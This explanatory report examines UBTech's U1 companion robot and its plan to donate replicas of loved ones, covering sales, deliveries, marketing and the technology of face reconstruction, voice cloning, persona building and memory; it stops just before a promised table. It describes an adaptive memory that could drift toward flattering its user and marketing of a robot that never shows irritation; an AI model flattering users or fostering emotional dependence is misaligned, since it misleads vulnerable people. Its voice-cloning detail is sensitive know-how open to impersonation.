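# UBTech's plan to build U1 robot replicas of dead or absent loved ones

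## What is the U1, and who is it for?

The U1 is a life-size humanoid robot with silicone skin that the Chinese robot maker UBTech sells as a home companion. UBTech launched it in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026 under a new consumer brand, UWORLD, at prices from 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) to 990,000 yuan (about $146,000). It comes in male and female versions, with microphones, cameras in the eyes and sensors in the chest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). Buyers can have its looks customised. At the launch, UBTech also promised to donate 100 units in 2026 that copy the faces and voices of particular people, so a U1 could stand in for a dead or absent relative.

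*Digital resurrection* means using a computer to create a likeness of a dead person that moves, speaks or converses. A *griefbot*, or deadbot, is a chatbot, avatar or voice program that imitates someone who has died. *Grief technology* is the broader term for products that use a dead person's data to comfort or occupy the bereaved. The standard U1 fits none of these terms because its face and character are not those of a real person. A *replica robot* has the face, voice and manner of a particular person, and a U1 of this kind would be grief technology only if that person were dead.

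### UBTech and its consumer brand

Zhou Jian (James Zhou in English) founded UBTech in March 2012 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) calls it the world's first publicly traded maker of humanoid robots. Until 2026 its best-known humanoids were the Walker series, which it sells mainly to industry.

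UBTech's revenue grew 53% in 2025 to 2.0 billion yuan, of which full-size humanoids brought in 820 million, according to 东方财富网's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026), a report on the finance portal Eastmoney. The company still made a net loss of 790 million yuan that year and has lost more than 4.2 billion since 2022, according to 阿尔法工场's *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？* (2026), a business column. The same column calculates that sales of 10,000 units of the cheapest U1 model would bring in about 1.2 billion yuan, more than half of UBTech's 2025 revenue. Some of the company's older product lines are shrinking, and revenue from robots for schools fell by almost half in the first six months of 2026.

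In its launch release, UBTECH (2026) calls UWORLD its "second growth engine" and describes 2023 to 2033 as the period when humanoids move from industry into everyday life. Michael Tam, who heads UWORLD, cited projections that the Chinese market for very lifelike humanoids could grow from tens of billions of yuan in 2026 to a trillion by 2036. The release does not say who made the projections.

Zhou also sees the robot as a platform. According to reporter 李 in *机器人女友来了！优必选重磅首发，最高售价99万元*, he told the launch audience that robots would replace the phone as the main way people use AI. He said a household robot would know which athlete and which meat its owner likes, and would recommend services without being asked. If that is the plan, UBTech would go on selling to its customers, whom it expects to be lonely, after they buy the robot.

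### Three models and their limits

The cheapest version, the U1 Lite, has only a partial body and costs 119,800 yuan. The U1 Pro has a full body and costs 169,800. The U1 Ultra, which UBTech describes as "high-dynamic", costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 for the male, more than five times the price of a Pro. According to figures UBTech gave to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026), the male body is 183 cm tall and weighs 42 kg, and the female is 168 cm tall and weighs 35.2 kg. Both are far lighter than a person of the same height. UBTech can probably make other sizes too, since it showed more than 50 robots of different builds at the launch, between 160 and 185 cm tall.

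Neither of the two cheaper models walks on its own or does housework, according to *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水*, a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), a summary of research from unnamed brokers, describes the Pro as a companion that stays at a fixed standing position. A Pro therefore can't climb stairs or follow its owner into the next room.

The Lite and the Pro are the only U1 models that cost between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, and neither does household chores. This undercuts Zhou's argument that "a price of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan is not too expensive" for a robot that can do chores, give emotional companionship and look appealing.

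The robots shown in Shenzhen also fell short of the advertising. 钛媒体's columnist reports a mechanical walk, stiff faces, and slow or mistaken replies in longer conversations. 雷达财经's *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (2026), published five days after the launch, likewise found that journalists and members of the public thought the real robots less attractive and less fluid than those in the promotional film. These are impressions from a launch event, and UBTech may have improved the robots before shipping any.

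The battery lasts two to four hours. According to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, critics objected that this would not last an owner through the night, and UBTech replied that this battery life is typical of full-size humanoids. The reply may well be true, but it compares the U1 with other robots, while the complaint was about how long a person wants company. The figure is also in some doubt, because a picture caption in 财新网's *优必选发布仿生陪伴机器人 称很可能进入乙游赛道* (2026), credited to UBTech's website, gives the Pro more than four hours (and lists the female body as a centimetre taller).

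Most other performance figures come from UBTech alone. The company claims 88 joints, coverage of "up to 90%" of basic human movements, and recognition of more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. It gives no test method for any of these figures. The movement claim is especially hard to interpret because the release applies it to the whole series, and two of the three models cannot walk.

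UBTech allows only adults to buy or use the U1, yet the intended recipients of the donation programme include children growing up apart from a parent.

### The buyers UBTech has in mind

UBTech justifies the U1 with figures on loneliness. By its count, over 90 million Chinese adults live by themselves, and 118 million older people are "empty-nest" seniors, meaning that their children have left home. It also says an estimated 10% to 20% of those living alone, or about 9 to 18 million people, meet the clinical criteria for a mental health disorder. The release gives no source for these numbers. Even if they are right, they show how many people might want company, but are little help in estimating how many would want it from a robot or could pay for one.

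The price excludes many potential buyers, and the columnist in 钛媒体 expects the actual buyers for now to be technology enthusiasts and rich people who like to own new things first. The limits on movement also make the U1 less suitable for older people living alone, who often need somebody to fetch and carry, while a Pro can only talk. UBTech's list of uses extends well beyond the home and includes hotel reception, exhibitions, tourism, research, teaching, elder care and psychological support.

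UBTech vice-president Jiao Jichao has said that humanoid robots need at least another eight to ten years to enter the home, 东方财富网 reports. This seems at odds with the company taking deposits for a household humanoid, though he was speaking of humanoids in general, and a robot that stands still and talks is easier to build than one that cooks.

UBTech insists that the U1 is an emotional companion and that it does not market the robot as a boyfriend, girlfriend or romantic partner. It also says the Chinese authorities support and recognise this direction. Some of its own choices make the distinction less clear. It announced the brand on 20 May, an unofficial lovers' day in China because the digits of the date sound like "I love you". Tam told the launch audience that the male robot, Lingye, had to have a hard, clear jawline. According to the headline of 财新网's launch report, UBTech said it was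 very likely to move into "otome" games, which are romance games made mainly for women. In the Chinese press, 李's article opens with the words "the robot girlfriend is here".

On 4 July, two industry bodies, including the China Machinery Industry Federation, published an appeal for ethical limits on companion humanoids and better protection of personal information. The appeal suggests that acceptance of such robots in China comes with conditions, though it does not show that the government disapproves of the U1.

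### Orders and deliveries

UBTech opened presales on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June 2026. At the launch four weeks later, Zhou said orders had passed 10,000, and Tam then gave the total as 13,361. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) reported 11,000 for the same day. All three figures come from the company and may differ only because of rounding and late counting.

To place an order, a buyer put down a deposit of 3,000 yuan, which is 2.5% of the price of the cheapest model. The deposit was unconditionally refundable until 15 July, the deadline for paying the balance. UBTech has not published how many buyers went on to pay, as the columnist in 钛媒体 notes, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 13,361 orders were firm purchases and how many were only expressions of interest.

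Even a fraction of that number would be a large increase for UBTech, which sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Zhou nevertheless set a goal of building capacity for 50,000 lifelike robots in 2026 and said the company would try to fill every order by 31 December. About two months later, on an earnings call at the end of August, chief financial officer Zhang Ju said UBTech could deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 U1s in 2026, or between 11% and 15% of the orders it had announced.

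UBTech blames production. The silicone skin and miniature motors need a new manufacturing process, and the head alone has 19 joints to produce more than 30 small facial expressions. Zhou has said that workers still have to finish some details by hand. The broker research in 中财网 also cites a low yield of usable skin, an unsettled supply of non-standard motors and a delayed factory in Guangxi. These problems affect replicas too, because a face made for one customer is unlikely to need less handwork than one made for thousands.

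Deliveries officially began on 16 September. The first recipients were two car-dealer groups, Yongda in Shanghai and Bosi in Beijing, and a robot theme park in South Korea. There, a U1 greets visitors and draws a crowd rather than keeping a widower company. The 钛媒体 column cautions that some of these machines may be on lease or on display, because UBTech's agreement with Bosi covers rental as well as retail.

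Twelve days later, accounts of the Pro's delivery conflicted. Reports had appeared that UBTech was postponing it until 30 November. When a newspaper asked UBTech's JD.com store, customer service said the robot was still on presale and none had shipped. The company told the same newspaper that the reports were wrong and that it was shipping in batches, in the order customers had booked. 杨 (2026) records both answers in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*. Both can be true if the early machines went to businesses and customer service was speaking only about the store's own customers. It is harder to see why Bosi would be near the front if UBTech shipped in order of booking, because Bosi signed its agreement on 15 July and the public had been paying deposits since early June. Bosi may have booked before it signed.

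Since then, the larger orders have come from businesses. On 9 November, a China Telecom subsidiary agreed to work with UBTech towards 100,000 robots over three years, including both wheeled and lifelike humanoids. Two days later, Yongda ordered 400 U1 Pros, worth about 68 million yuan at list price, for delivery by the end of the year. It will use them for product trials, sales promotion and customer service. 东方财富网's *独家|机器人车模来了！优必选首次披露超仿生人形机器人大额订单* (2026) reports UBTech's statement that this was the first large U1 order it had disclosed. The order accounts for 20% to 27% of the robots UBTech now expects to deliver in 2026, leaving at most 1,600 for other customers.

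The number of U1s delivered to private homes is unknown. The November coverage of the Yongda order gives no running total of deliveries, and news searches found no owner's account of living with one.

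## What exactly has UBTech promised about copying a person?

UBTech has made two offers that news coverage often merges. Paying customers can change some of how their U1 looks. Separately, UBTech plans to donate 100 replica robots in 2026 through the Human-Robot Companionship Initiative. UBTech has explicitly promised to copy a real person only in the donation programme.

English-language reports blur this distinction and suggest a much broader service than UBTech's own online shop has described. The summary of CNA's *Chinese firm UBTech sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026), an AFP story, describes the U1 as a robot that buyers can have "customised to resemble loved ones or celebrities". *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* (Mehrotra, 2026) says customised versions can recreate a person's face and voice. Readers could easily conclude from these reports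 that any widow who can afford a U1 can have it made as a copy of her husband.

### What paying customers can customise

每日经济新闻's *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (2026), a newspaper report from June, says the features UBTech advertised before the launch included "multi-dimensional" customisation of the robot's appearance and partnerships with the owners of popular characters. One fan of anime and games told the paper that the U1 would sell out if it cost about 100,000 yuan and came with a tie-in to a romance game. The paper also reported worries that custom robots could resemble real people closely enough to fall into a legal grey area.

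UBTech did not discuss any such partnership at the launch, and 每日经济新闻 found two days later that these fans were losing interest. 顾 (2026), in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, asked UBTech's JD.com store about custom faces. Customer service replied that buyers could choose only the hair, clothing and make-up, because the robot's structure and the mould-making process ruled out anything else in the short term.

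This is hard to reconcile with AFP's summary. UBTech may be willing to negotiate special orders that the store doesn't know about, and in September the store and the company also gave different answers about deliveries. But the store's answer is more specific than AFP's summary and includes a technical reason. An article reposted by the portal 中华网 does claim that buyers can customize the facial features and personality, but it names no source.

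UBTech's production plans also seem better suited to standard faces than individual ones. The company wants machines to insert the eyebrows and eyelashes, which workers used to do by hand, according to Science and Technology Daily. Vice-president Jiao Jichao told the paper that UBTech is also trying to make the silicone faces move consistently across robots. A replica, however, needs a unique face, and Zhou acknowledged that making lifelike robots to order is extremely challenging for a manufacturer.

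UBTech has not published a price for a replica. The list prices are for robots with one of the company's own faces, and a mould for a single customer would presumably cost extra. The store told 顾 that buyers cannot return a U1 without a reason once it has shipped, because it counts as a custom product. If UBTech applied the same terms to replicas, a family who found the likeness upsetting could not return it for that reason alone.

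### What the donated robots would copy

UBTECH's English launch release has the fullest description of the donated robots. The company says it will use "3D facial reconstruction and voiceprint-based identity replication technologies to recreate designated individuals". It also promises a model for emotional conversation, a "dedicated" long-term memory system and "structured psychological support services".

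UBTech promises to copy a person's face and voice, but does not mention their character, opinions or habits of speech. It also does not mention using letters or messages to imitate these traits.

Cheng, in *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, describes the U1's memory as a record of its user, which lets the robot respond to changes in the user's condition over the life of the product. A robot with a dead man's face might therefore remember what his widow told it last week but know nothing about their wedding unless somebody supplied the details.

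A manager at another company, the Hangzhou firm 心识宇宙, told Zhejiang Daily for a report on the U1 that an AI trained on a user's own words and way of thinking can gradually reproduce that person's character traits. UBTech makes no such claim in its release.

UBTech also does not explain who would choose the "designated" person, or whether that person has to be dead. The release never uses the word "deceased". As it is worded, a robot could copy a father who works in another city as well as one who has died.

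UBTech's privacy assurances are of limited help here because they concern the robot's user. Jiao told Science and Technology Daily that the company avoids collecting data from customers by training the robot's expressions on simulated people. Simulated people cannot be enough for a replica, which needs a real person's face and voice. UBTech also says users can view, export and delete their own data at any time, but it has not explained who would control the images and recordings of the person copied.

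### Chinese and English wordings

证券时报's launch-day notice, *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付* (2026), gives the programme's Chinese name as 人机伴独工程, roughly "human-robot project to accompany the solitary". The character 独, "alone", appears in the Chinese terms for living alone (独居) and for parents who have lost their only child (失独). The Chinese name can therefore suggest bereavement, which "Human-Robot Companionship Initiative" does not.

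The recipients also differ between accounts of the programme. Cheng adapted the article from Huang Nan's piece for the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, so its list of recipients is probably closer to what the Chinese audience heard.

| Account | Recipients named | What UBTech would copy |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, English launch release | Children growing up apart from one or both parents; older adults living alone; families facing difficult circumstances | The face and voice of "designated individuals" |
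| Cheng, from a Chinese article | Empty-nest seniors; families who have lost their only child; families of officially recognised martyrs | A "designated likeness", using face and voice |
| 证券时报, Chinese news notice | None | Not specified; the robots are "customised" |

The two lists may not conflict. Both are introduced as examples, so each could be part of a longer list, and "families facing difficult circumstances" might be a tactful term for bereaved parents.

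Still, a reader of the English release could reasonably see the programme as a response to loneliness, while a reader of Cheng's account would be more likely to see it as digital resurrection. Two of the three groups in Cheng's list are bereaved by definition, since "martyr" is an official Chinese title for people who died serving the country or the public. For these families, the obvious person to copy is the one who died, although Cheng does not say so. No group in the English list has to be bereaved, and many children who live apart from their parents have parents who are alive.

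The full-body U1 models are as tall as adults, and UBTech has not addressed how it would copy a dead child, if it does intend to. Parents who lost a young child would need a much smaller robot or have to accept a guess at the adult their child might have become.

UBTech's claims about mental health are also bolder in Chinese. China Science Daily quotes Tam as calling human-robot companionship a "brand-new solution" for mental health. In the English release, it is "a new approach to supporting mental well-being". The release cites no clinical trial for either claim and names no psychologist, clinic or charity that would help provide the promised support.

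On both lists, the intended recipients of the donated robots are older, younger or more vulnerable than UBTech's typical customer. Jiao said in August that most people who had reserved a U1 were young, with a relatively high proportion of women, according to Phoenix's AI research unit.

### Children and the adults-only rule

The English release lists children first among the groups it names, so it matters whether UBTech's adults-only rule covers using the robot or only buying it. 每日经济新闻 reported that it covered both, but 顾 quotes a notice on UBTech's website that mentions only buying.

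If the restriction covers only buying, a grandparent could perhaps accept a donated robot on a child's behalf. If it also covers use, UBTech is planning to give children a product its own terms say they should not use. The company could make a children's version with different software and adult supervision, but it did not mention one in the launch release.

UBTech could have cleared this up on 6 July, when it responded to criticism of the U1 in Beijing News, but the answers the paper reported were about battery life and whether the robot was a romantic partner. Cheng's list does not include children. UBTech may have described the programme differently to its Chinese audience, or the article may have left children out.

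### Promises of loyalty and love

The most striking sales language about the U1 is a quotation used as the summary of AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026). It begins "It will never betray you, will always be loyal to you" and goes on to promise unconditional love. The summary does not name the speaker, who could have been a UBTech executive, a customer or a visitor to the launch. The phrase "eternal love" appears in neither of the two English releases that UBTech issued after the event, so there is no good reason to attribute it to the company.

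Other statements do have a named speaker. Zhejiang Daily quotes Zhou as saying that the robot "won't say 'you're so annoying'" and will keep its owner company whatever the owner wants to play. Beijing News reports that Tam said at the launch that UWORLD aimed to make robots that were good-looking, considerate, responsive and available at any time. Zhou and Tam promise patience and availability but not love, though the difference may seem small to a lonely customer.

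This way of selling the robot is hard to reconcile with copying a real person. Parents and spouses sometimes get annoyed, so a replica that never showed irritation would be less like the person it copied, while one that did would break Zhou's promise. UBTech has not explained how it would choose between a faithful copy and a pleasant one.

This kind of advertising also faces some regulatory pressure. Zhejiang Daily reports that Chinese rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July, prohibit providers from pleasing users excessively or encouraging emotional dependence. The industry appeal of 4 July also called for companies to apply ethical standards to their advertising as well as product design.

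### UBTech's ethics committee

UBTech announced an ethics committee for AI and robotics at the same event as the donation programme. According to 顾, its job is to review the ethics of the company's work, assess risks and provide continuing supervision. UBTech had started publicly recruiting outside advisers only a week earlier. 顾 calls the committee's founding hasty and sees it as close to an admission that the product raises ethical problems. A reporter for Phoenix Tech similarly described both the committee and the donation programme as attempts to prevent controversies.

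Tam told Science and Technology Daily that UBTech was the first company in its industry to start building a system of ethical oversight. The paper dates this work to 2023 and adds that UBTech took part in discussions of the European Union's AI Act. On 4 July, the company said it had an ethics charter, review procedures, operating rules and risk assessment guidelines.

The published descriptions of these documents mention no rule on copying a person. For example, UBTech has not said whether the committee must approve each replica, or whether there are limits on what a robot may say in a dead person's voice. If the committee was formed only on the day of the launch, it cannot have reviewed the donation programme before UBTech announced it, though staff working under the earlier system may have.

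It is also unclear who sits on the committee, because reports of its founding describe its duties but don't list its members. UBTech has named only one outside expert, Yan Jianguo, who heads the central legal committee of the Jiusan Society, one of China's minor political parties. UBTech appointed Yan to chair a panel of legal advisers, which appears to be separate from the committee, and says it hopes outside experts will review its technology and products independently. Yan told Science and Technology Daily that regulating humanoid robots within the law "is also a new subject for us".

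### Progress on the 100 robots

UBTech's launch release does not explain how families can apply for a donated robot, how the company will choose among them, or which model they would receive. At list price, 100 of the cheapest U1s would be worth about 12 million yuan, and 100 of the most expensive about 99 million. The choice of model also matters to the recipients, since a Lite would give them only part of a body.

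The programme is small compared with the need that UBTech describes. Even if all 100 robots went to empty-nest seniors, there would be fewer than one for every million of them. But 100 robots would be 5% to 7% of the U1s that UBTech now expects to deliver in 2026, and each would need its own face.

The company has said little about the programme since the launch. UBTECH (2026) issued another English release on 7 July that covered the robot, the brand and the company's strategy, but did not mention the donation or replicas.

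By early December 2026, there were no known reports of a donated replica reaching a recipient. UBTech may have delivered some privately, and a grieving family could have good reasons to avoid publicity. But the September deliveries to car dealers were public, and a first donation would probably have attracted more attention. UBTech has until 31 December to meet its target.

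## How would a robot copy of a particular person be made?

A replica robot needs a face, a voice, a personality and a memory, and engineers would have to make each of them separately. UBTech has not explained how its "3D facial reconstruction" or "voiceprint-based identity replication" works, or how many photographs and recordings it needs. Published research shows how each part can be made, though UBTech may make some of them differently.

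An invented case illustrates the difficulties. A woman dies at 71, and her daughter applies for a replica. The mother was 155 cm tall and spoke Sichuanese, a dialect of Mandarin. She left 40 photographs from the last 30 years of her life, ten minutes of voicemail and no video.

### Recovering a face from photographs

A living person could sit for a 3D scan, which measures the face directly, often to within a fraction of a millimetre. The daughter has only photographs, which do not record depth, so many differently shaped heads could produce the same picture.

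Software narrows the choice with a *morphable model*, a statistical description of the human face that researchers build from scans of many people. In simplified form, the model describes any face as:

face = average face + identity adjustments + expression adjustments

Each adjustment is a typical way faces vary, such as a wider jaw or a raised lip, multiplied by a number. The software picks numbers, draws the resulting face with a guessed camera position and lighting, and compares the drawing with the photograph. It then changes the numbers until the two match. With several photographs of one person, it can keep the numbers for identity the same in all of them and vary only the rest.

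Newer methods give the software more to match. For *Pixel3DMM* (2025), Giebenhain, Kirschstein and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate, for every pixel, which point on a standard face it shows and which way the skin faces there, then fitted a morphable model to those estimates. On faces with posed expressions, their reconstructions were over 15% more accurate than those of the best earlier methods.

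Errors in reconstructing the shape of a face are already small. In *Towards Metrical Reconstruction of Human Faces* (2022), Zielonka, Bolkart and Thies reported a median error of about 0.9 mm on a standard test that compares reconstructions with 3D scans. That test rescales each reconstruction to fit the scan, so it doesn't measure errors in head size. Without rescaling, the median error was about 1.1 mm. Half the points on a face have errors larger than the median, though, and a daughter may notice an error around the eyes that a stranger would miss.

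The mother's 40 photographs would also be less useful than one might expect. Her face changed over 30 years, so her daughter would have to choose an age, and perhaps only six or seven pictures show her near that age. Close-up phone pictures exaggerate the nose. If no picture shows the back of her head or her ears, the software will fill in a shape close to the average, or an artist will have to decide how they look.

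### Casting the face in silicone

To turn a digital head into a robot's face, a workshop can print or carve a solid version, make a mould from it and pour in coloured silicone. Workers then add the hair and attach the skin to the motors.

Jiao Jichao of UBTech told Science and Technology Daily that the U1's head alone has 2,000 to 3,000 parts. That is 60% to 70% as many as in the whole body of the Walker S2, the company's industrial humanoid. The head's parts all have to fit under the new face. Extra silicone could give the mother broader cheekbones but could not make her face narrower than the mechanism underneath. UBTech has not said whether it would build a different skull for each replica.

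Jiao also said that a steel mechanism moves very differently once elastic silicone covers it. UBTech's engineers therefore collect data on how the skin responds to the motors and use it to correct the movements. A face with a different shape and thickness would stretch differently, so they would probably have to repeat some of this work for every replica.

A robot that looks like a particular person when still could lose the likeness when its face moves. Cheng reports that the U1 has more than 300 "composite micro-expressions", a figure that may include combinations of simpler ones, but these did not come from the mother. If she always smiled first with one side of her mouth, the robot would not learn this from the simulated people UBTech uses for training. Engineers could learn it from video, but still photographs mostly show a smile after it has formed.

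### Cloning the voice

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. UBTech's wording suggests that its software uses a voiceprint to speak new sentences in the person's voice, a technique called voice cloning, but the company has not described the process.

Cloning a voice no longer takes much recorded speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a system that could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording, far less than the mother's ten minutes. Three seconds was enough because VALL-E had already learned from 60,000 hours of English speech how voices vary.

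Her dialect is probably not an obstacle either. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) describes a system trained on a million hours of speech in nine languages and 18 Chinese dialects. A language model first turns the text into codes for speech sounds. A second model uses a sample of the target voice to turn those codes into a detailed sound pattern, and a third converts the pattern into audio. The largest version of the language model has only 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so a robot could plausibly run it without a server. UBTech has not said which dialects a replica could speak.

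Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, these listeners heard short clips of strangers, and a daughter who has heard her mother's voice for decades would be much harder to convince.

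The quality of the recordings matters too. Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which is why callers sound muffled. Software would have to guess the missing part of the mother's voice or reproduce the muffled sound. Her messages also contain a narrow range of speech, so if she never laughed, sang or lost her temper on voicemail, the software would have to base those sounds on other people's voices.

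### Giving a language model her character

UBTech has not promised to copy anyone's personality, but any replica that talks will have one. If a replica of a mother isn't given her personality, for example, her daughter will hear UBTech's standard companion speaking in her mother's voice.

The simplest way to give a language model a character is with a *prompt*, instructions it receives before the conversation. The daughter might write that her mother was a retired nurse who teased people she liked and never discussed money. The model would play this part and fill in the rest from what it had learned about people in general, including retired nurses.

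Engineers can give the model access to more facts by adding *retrieval*. Software divides letters, diaries and family stories into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the daughter asks about the wedding, the software does the same with her question, finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. This can work well for facts that somebody wrote down, but it cannot recover anything else.

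Further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the model itself. Engineers show it many examples of how a person wrote or spoke and adjust its parameters until it produces similar text. Fine-tuning suits someone who left years of messages. The mother's voicemail contains only about 1,500 words, assuming she spoke 150 words a minute, and many of them are probably about when she would be home and whether her daughter had eaten. A model trained on so few examples could end up talking as if it were leaving a message, even in conversation.

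The best measurements of such copies come from living people, because researchers can compare the copy's answers with the person's. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The models matched about 69% of the participants' answers to a long social survey. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers. The researchers divided 69 by 81 to score the models at 85% of the participants' own consistency.

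Much of that score did not depend on knowing the individual. Models given only basic facts, such as a person's age, race and political views, scored 71%. Many people of the same background give the same answers, but a family would care most about the answers that set their mother apart.

The evidence on those differences is less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested models of individual Americans, built from their answers to a large set of earlier questions, against the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a model's answers and the person's was about 0.2. If that figure held for a typical question, the models would account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.2 squared). Newer language models may do better. But both research teams had far more information about each person than ten minutes of voicemail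 would provide, and the mother can no longer give an interview.

### Storing new memories

A replica also has to remember what happens after it arrives. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to save the important parts and retrieve them later.

Chen Songqing, the founder of a technology company in Guangzhou, told 每日经济新闻 that he thinks the U1 works like a retrieval system that runs constantly. In his account, it records the user's preferences and emotional patterns, builds a "personality file" and adjusts to the user's reactions. Chen was commenting as an outsider. UBTech calls its system Agent Memory OS and advertises encrypted storage on the robot, but has not published the design.

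Such systems have had difficulty remembering information over long periods. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested chat assistants on long conversation histories and found that accuracy fell by about 30% when they had to remember information across many sessions. Models have improved a lot since then. UBTech has not published a comparable test of the U1, although it presents the robot as a companion that people will keep for years.

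A memory that adjusts to the user can also make a replica less like the person it copies. UBTech's June advertising described the U1's language model as one that the owner "raises", as players raise a character in some games. Suppose the daughter responds warmly when the robot agrees with her and goes quiet when it criticises her. Software that adapts to her reactions would gradually criticise her less. After a year, the replica might know the daughter much better but resemble her mother less than it did on the first day. UBTech could prevent this by keeping the replica's character fixed while it adds memories, but has not said whether it would.

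### Matching the lips and face to the words

When the robot speaks, software has to work out a mouth shape for each sound and send instructions to the motors. The News International's *UBTech launches U1 humanoid robots for emotional companionship in China* (2026) quotes Jiao as saying one of the biggest challenges was making the facial expressions match speech and emotion.

UBTech says the robot's lips stay within 20 milliseconds of the sound. If this is right, the timing should look natural. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, tells broadcasters that viewers start to notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late.

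A robot can move its lips in time with speech but still form the wrong shapes. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a soft silicone face. The robot first made thousands of random expressions in front of a mirror, so that software could learn how each motor changed the face. The software then learned from videos of people talking. The robot could move its lips to speech in several languages, but the researchers still had trouble with sounds such as "b", which needs closed lips, and "w", which needs rounded ones. UBTech has published a figure for delay but none for the accuracy of the mouth shapes.

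The 20 milliseconds also exclude the wait before the robot answers. UBTech describes a fast system that gives an "intuitive" response in 500 milliseconds and a slow one that uses a much larger model for reasoning. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) found that speakers of ten languages waited an average of about 200 milliseconds before answering a question. Half a second would be slightly slow but tolerable.

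It is not clear what UBTech counts as a response. It could be the first word of an answer, or only a nod or an "mm" while the larger model prepares one. This might explain why accounts of the launch differ. Science and Technology Daily's reporter noticed no delay in the robots' speech, while the columnist in 钛媒体 described slow replies in longer conversations. The short responses would also matter in a replica, because people say "mm" differently.

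### Reading the user's emotions

The U1 is supposed to respond to the user's mood as well as their words. A shop's blog post, *Beyond a machine*, lists eye tracking, six microphones and two cameras for depth vision. Cheng also describes an electronic skin that detects where and how hard someone touches the robot, so that it can react to a hug. UBTech says the robot can decide when to speak, without a wake word. Some of these sensors must therefore stay on whenever the robot is ready to respond.

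Suppose that the robot recognises emotions with exactly 90% accuracy, the bottom of the range that UBTech claims, that this holds for each separate reading, and that the robot takes 50 readings in an evening. The expected number of errors is:

50 × 0.10 = 5

If the errors are independent, the chance of an evening without any is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Many errors, such as mistaking calm for contentment, would do no harm. But a mistake could also lead the replica to make a cheerful remark in the mother's voice while her daughter is trying not to cry.

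Real errors would probably not be independent. If the daughter tends to smile when she is upset, the robot could misread her in the same way all evening. It could also make fewer mistakes by combining several readings before it reacts.

The 90% figure might not hold in a real home if UBTech tested the robot on actors, who exaggerate emotions and are easier to read than tired people. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, concluded that facial movements do not reliably show what someone feels, because people express the same emotion in different ways. The robot can also use the user's voice and words, which should help, but even a close relative cannot always tell how someone feels.

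### What can run inside the robot

UBTech promises "local-first processing" and "minimal cloud dependency". Chang reports that the emotional model runs on the robot, on an RK3588 chip from the Chinese company Rockchip, and that user data stays on the device. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the model UBTech describes for the slow system.

China Science Daily puts that model at the scale of 100 billion parameters, while the English release says "hundreds of billions". Engineers often compress a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. For the smaller figure, the memory needed is:

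100 billion × 4 bits = 400 billion bits = 50 billion bytes, or about 50 GB

The RK3588 can address at most 32 GB of memory, at least 18 GB less than the model would need. The robot's operating system, cameras and conversation would also need memory. A model with 200 billion parameters would need 100 GB.

Stronger compression would not solve the problem. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would shrink to 25 GB and could just fit, but its answers would probably get worse. It could also produce only one or two words a second, slower than normal speech, because the RK3588 reads memory at roughly 30 to 40 GB a second and has to read all of a conventional model's parameters for each word or part of a word. Some models are faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but they still need enough memory to store all of them.

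A much smaller model could run on this chip. One with 7 billion parameters would take up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and might produce up to ten words or parts of words a second, which is fast enough for conversation. Most likely, then, a small model on the robot handles quick replies while a server runs the large one. Chang's report would then be correct about the small model and perhaps about stored data, but it would not describe everything the robot does.

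The U1 may have another processor. humanoid.guide's *U1 Pro*, a specification page marked "Not Verified", lists a chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second, compared with about 6 trillion for the RK3588's AI unit. The page is weak evidence because it also gives the Pro a walking speed, although other reports say the robot cannot walk. A faster processor would help with the large model only if it came with enough memory, and UBTech has not published how much memory the robot has.

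If the large model does run on a server, "local-first" can still be accurate, since Cheng reports that UBTech avoids uploads "unless necessary". But the questions that need the large model are likely to be the difficult and personal ones. If the daughter asked why her parents separated, the robot would have to send the server her question and any family records that could help answer it. If the internet connection failed, the robot would have only the small model, and the replica of her mother might suddenly seem less intelligent.

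### What the daughter's material leaves out

The daughter remembers some things about her mother that are not in the photographs or the voicemail. The table is based on the assumption that UBTech would use one of its existing robot bodies.

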